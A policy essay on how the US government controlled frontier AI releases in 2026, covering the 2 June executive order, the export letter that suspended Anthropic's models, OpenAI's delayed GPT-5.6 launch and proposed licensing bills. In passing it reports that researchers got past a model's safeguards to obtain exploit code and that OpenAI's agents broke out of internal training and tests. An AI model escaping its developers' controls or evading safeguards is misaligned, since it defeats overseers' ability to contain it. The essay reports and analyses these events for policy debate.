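The 10^26 threshold in China's export draft comes from a US reporting requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025. By June 2026, his officials were deciding without a standing procedure who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.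 Companies had to report their security measures, their red-team results and who held the model weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

This was in effect a federal registry of frontier models, with no power to refuse an entry. It suited catastrophic risk much better than China's 2022 registry because the duty began before training and covered models used only in-house. Its weakness was having little to record at first, since no model had reached the threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024.

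Trump ended the duty on his first day back in office. The new administration called it overly burdensome, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) continued to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By June 2026, Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. But a government that relies on agreements may know nothing about a developer that has not signed one, whereas the 2023 duty applied to everyone above the threshold.

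### The order of 2 June

Some officials wanted more than agreements. Before the order appeared, a few publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. Trump was due to sign a version of the order on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to PBS.

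The version Trump signed on 2 June was weaker. It allowed up to 30 days for government review, down from 90 in an earlier plan, according to Mondaq. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI chief, with securing the shorter period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also pushed for the clause against licensing, though Tech Policy Press notes that the May draft had already ruled licensing out.

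The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. A developer may ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will receive it next.

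Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, since the agency must assess AI models whether or not their makers cooperate. The order does impose that duty, but it gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model. Without the developer's help, the agency might have to wait until the model was on sale.

The order does not penalize companies that stay out. However, the law firm Skadden warns that those companies may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Mondaq likewise suggests that participation may become close to mandatory, because refusing could damage a company's reputation and attract national security scrutiny. Both made these predictions before anyone had seen the scheme operate.

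The clause against licensing is also narrow. It prevents officials from treating that section of the order as authority for a licence, preclearance or permit, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. The Miami Herald cited a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the launch.

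Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Miami Herald reports that the letter threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties.

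The export licensing order still allowed Americans to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone worldwide that day, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Press accounts summarized by the law firm Mayer Brown were more alarming, describing a bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

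Anthropic disputes that. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models and the task, while the letter offered no evidence to the contrary. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could have used a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick had no power to switch off.

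### Is access to a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, and lawyers see problems with both.

One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But the letter covered foreigners from every country, whatever they used the models for, and the firm finds no precedent for that.

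The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used the provision. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

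A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. A foreign customer sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it.

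The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Programmers can also work backwards from a program's machine-readable version to something like its source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The possibility of laborious copying is therefore a poor reason to treat ordinary use of a model as an export.

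On 23 June a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later. The episode set a precedent for the government stopping a model, but did not settle whether the law allows it.

### How access returned

The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place for Mythos 5 and allowed approved organizations that defend critical infrastructure to use it, including their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it was the less protected product.

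A letter of 30 June withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after the requirement took effect (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce.

In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The government's testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick ordered the models restricted and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

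When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also promised to give government testers more access before release to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to help them, and provide computing power for their research. It said it would quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards. The company describes these promises as building on its earlier cooperation. Their timing suggests they may also have helped settle the dispute, although neither side has said so.

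This episode looks a lot like the rounds of retuning and retesting in China's large-model filing, except that Anthropic had to repair a product its customers were already using.

### GPT-5.6 and a request from the White House

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked the company to limit the model to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. According to a source familiar with the matter, Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

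The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI announced that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), relaying a report on Altman's message to staff, describes officials approving customers case by case. Officials published no criteria for choosing the customers.

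OpenAI's own tests had not put the model in the company's highest category of cyber risk. Testers got the model to find the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, but not a working attack. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The public release followed on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default.

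### A framework that only some companies have read

The 2 June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself, which is supposed to explain how the government will protect a company's secrets and which partners will get early access.

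Officials went through the text with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but developers who were not there still did not know whether their models might be covered.

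Sources who had attended briefings told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it leaves out open models. Leaving them out is a serious gap, because officials could not withdraw an open-weight model after launch the way they withdrew Fable 5. China's export registration at least makes companies report such a release in advance.

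Keeping the framework private also helps the companies that have seen it, because a large laboratory can plan its next release around the government's expectations while a smaller competitor has to guess. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text.

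The White House had not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is unclear whether it had done so by December. The order has no expiry date, and as of December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the bills that would replace these arrangements with a law.

### Does this amount to licensing?

The White House denied from the start that it was overseeing AI models. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) quotes the denial, which came in a social media post about the 2 June order. The law firm WilmerHale read the order in much the same way in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, writing that developers kept control over when to release a model and that the government had no veto.

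| Measure | Legal basis | Who decided | Published criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, October 2023 | Defense Production Act | No decision needed; companies only had to report | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | No refusal to appeal against |
| Voluntary access, 2 June 2026 | Executive order | NSA director, on which models are covered | None; the threshold is classified | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
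| Export letter, 12 June 2026 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Commerce secretary | None | No published process; a customer sued |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June 2026 | None cited; a request | Two White House offices made the request, and the White House cleared the launch | None | None |

The denial is accurate about the order. Nobody used the order to stop a release in June, and the framework it called for did not yet exist. But the post appeared before the letter to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI, so it does not cover either.

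Lutnick's letter to Anthropic explicitly demanded a licence, so it was open licensing, at least for foreigners. Only the effect on American users was unofficial. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers, a quotation that Roytburg and Nolan repeat.

GPT-5.6 is the better test of de facto licensing because OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Some evidence supports that description. The company began discussing the release with officials before the letter to Anthropic, and nobody has reported a threat against it. It also planned two more weeks of internal testing before the full launch, so it might have waited for part of that time anyway.

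Even so, OpenAI had good reason to think it could not safely refuse. When the preview began, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks on Lutnick's orders, and Lutnick was asking whether the government had approved OpenAI's model. OpenAI disliked the arrangement but accepted it, and released the model widely only after the White House was satisfied, which made this de facto licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who has become a critic, makes the broader claim that the country has had an "informal" licensing system since Mythos.

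Ball's claim goes further than the evidence from June. Two companies had to hold back models within a few weeks of each other, but this does not show that every powerful model now needs permission. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini mentions no restriction on it. The clearest evidence would come from a developer that turned down a request and launched anyway, but no public account describes one.

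Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, made a similar assessment in a Chinese-language article, 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. She called the American arrangements a "soft compliance system" and argued that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

### Washington's improvisation and Beijing's published tests

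Officials in both countries turned a limited legal power into a much broader one, a veto that neither the Chinese Measures nor the American regulations describe. The CAC used a clause about filing after launch to hold chatbots back before launch, and the Commerce Department used export rules to withdraw a model from Americans.

Hogue-Spears contrasts published Chinese requirements with American improvisation, and is right about the content of the tests. A Chinese company can read the 31 risks and the pass marks months before it files. In June 2026, an American company had no published standard for how much hacking ability was too much or how strong its safeguards had to be. Anthropic had gone through government testing before launch, but this did not protect it from the export order.

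Some secrecy is reasonable in a test of hacking ability. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn what worried the agency. But these risks do not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can ask for reconsideration.

It was not even clear who made the decisions. Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic, two White House offices approached OpenAI, and under the June order the NSA director decides which models are covered. The House members asked who could restore access to Fable 5. In August, according to 高, the White House had still not put one official or department in charge, and the national cyber director and the treasury and commerce secretaries were leading the work together. A Chinese company knows it must satisfy the CAC, though it may have trouble predicting what the CAC will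 want.

The Chinese system becomes less predictable once the review begins. A full filing can take several months, far longer than Anthropic or OpenAI waited. But both companies had unusually good access to senior officials, and a smaller developer might have waited longer.

Outsiders could also follow the American decisions much more closely. Anthropic publicly rejected the government's reasoning on the day it received the letter. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and the lawsuit and the questions from Congress followed within two weeks. Anthropic's models came back after it had strengthened the safeguards and negotiated with officials, not because a court or Congress intervened, so this openness did not give it a remedy. But it did let people outside the government examine the legal basis and the evidence, which is difficult with a review whose unsuccessful applicants are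 not publicly known.

In its statement on the letter, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Neither the United States nor China had such a process for dangerous capabilities in June 2026. The American officials were examining a more relevant danger than the CAC's testers do, but they had much less of a procedure for handling it.

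### Was China a model?

There is no public sign that American officials had the Chinese review in mind. The 2 June order does not mention China or any foreign licensing system, and the comparison officials made was with the FDA. The law firm WilmerHale compares the order with Chinese regulation, but only to point out that the American scheme is less prescriptive.

China influenced the American decisions as a rival. Trump cited the lead over China when he cancelled the May signing, and the regulation behind the letter to Anthropic is partly meant to keep technology from Chinese military intelligence. The two countries' methods probably resemble each other because officials in both wanted to control a new product before their legislatures had passed a law for it, so they used the powers they had. The unpublished framework might still contain a feature taken from China, but the details that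 sources have described are not specific enough to suggest that.

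## American proposals for a model registry and for approval before release

When American officials held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, they had no law written for that purpose. Academics, senators and AI companies had been proposing one since 2023. Some wanted a government list of powerful models, while others wanted officials to approve each model before release. By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had become law.

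Most of the early proposals name the industries they took as examples, which makes it possible to check how much they owe to China.

### A list of models first

In July 2023 legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and technology publisher Tim O'Reilly published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They wanted developers of large generative models to register with the government before Congress settled on any wider scheme. They argued that American officials cannot sensibly regulate models they know nothing about, and did not base their case on anything Beijing had done.

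Hadfield then developed the idea into a design with McKernon and colleagues in a 2024 paper. Developers would report a model's architecture and size, and the data and computing power used to train it. The paper also surveys which safety evaluations are mature enough to be useful to a registry. The existing American threshold that could have triggered registration was President Biden's 10^26 operations.

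Under the paper's proposal, other companies could use only registered models, so a developer that didn't register would lose much of its market. This is the main penalty, and fines are secondary. App stores in China put similar pressure on developers by refusing to list apps without a filing number. Such pressure works well on a company that sells access to its model, but does little about someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

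McKernon and colleagues discuss China's registry as one of several that already exist, but they take their design mainly from registries in other high-impact industries. The fields they chose for the American registry support this, since they concentrate on the scale of the model, while the known parts of the Chinese form mostly cover data sources and who is responsible. The proposal therefore counts as resembling China's registry rather than borrowing from it.

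A newer bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors without human help, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Its sponsors present it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A registry of finished models would miss much of this research because it happens inside companies before there is a model to register.

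### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

The best-known early call for licensing came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government then began to worry more about overregulation. Altman's position also changed, and in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI.

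Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest early argument for licences in a July 2023 paper. Their scheme has three parts: safety standards, registration and reporting to keep officials informed, and enforcement of the standards, possibly through licensing. They note that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which gave critics an early reason to suspect that licensing suited the leading companies.

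In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent oversight body for AI in their one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

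The framework treats China as an adversary, calling for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia. In January 2025 Hawley introduced a separate bill to stop Americans from importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. Given these positions, it seems unlikely that he took a licensing scheme from China.

Later in 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department has long experience with secret and dangerous technology because it runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear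 weapons.

Supporters often mention drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants together, but the three systems work differently.

| Industry | How the government controls the product | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The company may start human trials 30 days after applying unless the FDA orders a hold, but may sell the drug only after the FDA approves the results | One check before internal use and a stricter one before release |
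| Aircraft | The company and the FAA agree on tests of a design, and the FAA certifies it | Testing against an agreed safety case, as in *Certified Safe* |
| Nuclear plants | The operator needs a licence to build and run the plant, and federal inspectors work at the site | Permission before training, and evaluators inside the company |

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. A licence without required experiments would not qualify, nor would required tests that could not lead to refusal.

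They find that AI fits this approach badly in several ways. The product is hard to define because a company can retrain a model or connect it to new tools the day after approval, whereas a pill has the same chemistry in every pharmacy. The harms are also deeply uncertain. A drug trial can estimate how many patients will suffer liver damage, but nobody can give a well-founded probability that a model will help someone start an epidemic. An epidemic would also harm people who never used the product, which an ordinary trial doesn't measure. And several companies may share responsibility, since one trains the model, another hosts it and a third builds the app.

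Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They expect better tests and experience with lighter regulation could overcome some of these problems. That is a good argument for starting with registration and audits, provided nothing irreversible happens while regulators are learning.

### The road to three bills

In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered cybersecurity, research, the workforce and catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it.

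State laws were a major point of dispute. The draft would have overridden state rules on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought this clause would make the bill do more harm than good overall.

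On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took only seven weeks, which is quick for Congress. On the same day two other representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). This requirement would not help with open-weight models that other people had already downloaded.

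By September, senators were working on their own text. Negotiators wanted it to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

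Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

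Anthropic had some reason to want a defined threshold, having lost two models for more than two weeks because of a letter that gave no specific reasons. But "imminent" is a very demanding standard for an unreleased model. Officials might have strong evidence that a model could help build a weapon and still be unable to show that anyone was about to use it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after similar criticism from safety advocates.

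The proposals differ partly in who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft requires the government to show that a model is dangerous, just as the government had to show before 1938 that a drug's label was false. A licensing law would instead require the developer to show that the model is safe enough. When the evidence is poor, as it often is for AI, the burden of proof largely determines whether the model is released.

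### What the three bills would do

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable political shift. Just the summer before, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had been promising companies one national standard instead of differing state rules.

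**The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced this bill on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalizing what the Trump administration already does, and it probably grew out of that practice more than any foreign law. Schiff had explained the thinking behind such a law in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He cited the precedent of social media, where Congress had let private companies regulate themselves, and praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

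Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The government would set safety standards and place its own evaluators inside companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

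The draft would also let CAISI require a company to set and keep within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. None of the Chinese procedures includes anything like these powers.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. It relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and any later substantial modification, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). It placed heavier duties on developers that had spent more on AI over the previous 36 months, and it counted spending by affiliates so that a large company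 could not avoid those duties by splitting itself up. The duties included model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, possibly in part because it no longer includes the single national standard.

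| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does it regulate?** | The release of advanced models | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally, and how fast companies develop them | Frontier models and their developers |
| **What triggers the duty?** | A planned release | A planned deployment, internal or external | In the July version, 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big spenders |
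| **When does it fall due?** | Before release | Before internal or external deployment, and during development where CAISI sets limits | Through continuing audits and reports; in the July version, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training |
| **What does the company hand over?** | Its model, for outside testing | Access for resident evaluators, a safety framework and incident reports | In the July version, model cards, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports |
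| **Who tests, and for what?** | Independent organizations, for whether the model merits approval | Government evaluators, against government safety standards | Independent organizations, for catastrophic risk but without binding federal standards |
| **Can the state refuse?** | Yes, and nothing comes out without approval | Yes, the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Yes, but a model can come out unless the government acts |

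On appeals, the SAFE outline promises "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues describe no appeal procedure in any of the bills. Companies would most need one under MONITOR, because officials could stop a product by not answering.

The bills would also have applied differently to the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of internal training and tests. MONITOR's rule about release would not have applied. SAFE also covers internal deployment, but a model still in training might not count as deployed. Resident evaluators might still have noticed the problem, and CAISI's power to require human oversight seems more useful here than a final test.

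Congress has little time left to pass the three bills. They will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help two of the three. Only SAFE has sponsors from both parties, but one Republican sponsor is little support for a bill that President Trump would have to sign.

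### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Critics of licensing worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape a regulator to suit themselves. A large laboratory can afford lawyers and a testing department. An approval costing $5 million would hardly matter to a company spending billions on training, but it could put a start-up out of business. The companies' lobbying makes this worry reasonable. OpenAI asked for licences when it led the field, and Anthropic has now written a bill. Schiff was pleased that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but a skeptic could see that as a warning of capture.

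The sponsors' answer is to exempt small companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said in a statement that tying coverage to large research budgets lets smaller innovators build products instead of dealing with red tape. This is a fairly good answer for most start-ups, which build on other companies' models and will never approach 10^26 operations. It does less for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because that company would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor. Spending is also a poor measure of danger, since a model that was cheap to develop could still be unusually good at hacking.

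Companies can also capture the evaluators who test their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition is too weak, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Chinese companies that hire an agency to get them through a filing create the same incentive.

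The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the danger of relying on testers tied to the developer. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the plane, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House committee investigation found that these employees had conflicts of interest. The Federation's proposed clearinghouse, which would accredit and fund evaluators, would remove the direct link between developer and tester, as would government testing under SAFE.

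Government evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for years can come to see problems as the engineers do, or hope to join the company later. The closest American precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long each may stay at one site. In 2015 China's police ministry announced a plan that looks similar, to put security offices inside large internet companies, partly to deal with illegal content. SAFE's evaluators would look for dangerous capabilities, and they would be much more like nuclear inspectors than like the Chinese police, but the Chinese case is a reason to define in law what resident officials may look at.

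### Enough people to do the testing

In comments on a blueprint for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that an agency with a veto over releases needs people who can judge when to use it. A requirement for testing before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

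Staffing the reviews may be less of a problem than it sounds. Suppose five laboratories each release six models a year, and each review takes ten specialists four weeks. That is 1,200 weeks of work, or about 26 full-time staff if each works 46 weeks a year. But if each model also has ten updates that need an equally long review, the agency needs nearly 290 staff. The budget therefore depends more on what counts as a new model than on the number of companies, which gives a practical reason for Carpenter and Ezell's worry about defining the product. Shorter reviews for small updates would reduce the work, but only if officials could tell which updates were small.

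Hiring is the harder part, because people who know how to test a frontier model for hacking ability can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR partly avoid this problem by using private organizations, which can pay more than the government. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, favors a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition might well bring in talent and new methods, but it might also reward the most lenient verifier unless verifiers are penalized for their mistakes.

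The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. This seems right for now, since a market makes more sense when there are hundreds of products to test than when there are a few very important ones. Some private auditing will exist anyway, because a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

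The institute also argues that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to breaches of a developer's other duties. The SAFE draft includes such a rule. Liability would still put pressure on a company when the evaluators had missed something, but preventing a catastrophe is better than paying for one afterward, and few companies could pay for the worst cases.

### Delay

Requiring approval before release delays a model's benefits even when regulators approve it. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them, and a model that helps biologists may speed up useful research. Critics have long made this complaint about American drug regulation. After the 1962 law required approval before sale, they argued that patients were waiting years for medicines already available in Europe.

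In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use them to hire reviewers, which shortened the wait for approval. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. A similar fee could pay for AI testers, but the agency would then depend on money from the industry it regulates.

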